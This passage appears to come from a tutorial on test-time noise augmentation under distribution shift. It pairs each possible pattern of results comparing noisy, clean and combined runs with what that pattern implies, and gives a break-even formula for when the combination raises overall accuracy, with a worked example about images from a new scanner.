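| One noisy run and the combination are both well below the clean run | The noisy copies share an error that averaging cannot remove. Try weaker noise or a denoiser. |
| One noisy run is worse than the clean run, and the combination only matches it | Averaging repairs the damage the noise did. The clean run gives the same accuracy for one call. |
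| The combination beats the clean run by about as much on both datasets | The model has become more accurate in general, with no special benefit under shift. |
| The combination beats the clean run only on the shifted data | The noise helps with this shift. Another example of the shift would show whether the gain carries over. |
| Repeated unaltered runs gain as much as the noisy runs | The gain comes from repetition, and the noise is unnecessary. |
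| The combination is better on shifted data and worse on original data | Whether to use noise depends on how many inputs are shifted. |

If the combination gains g points on shifted data and loses l points on original data, it raises overall accuracy when the shifted share of inputs exceeds l/(l + g). With a gain of 6 points and a loss of 2, that share is 25%. A user who can tell which scanner produced an image can avoid the loss by adding noise only to images from the new scanner.
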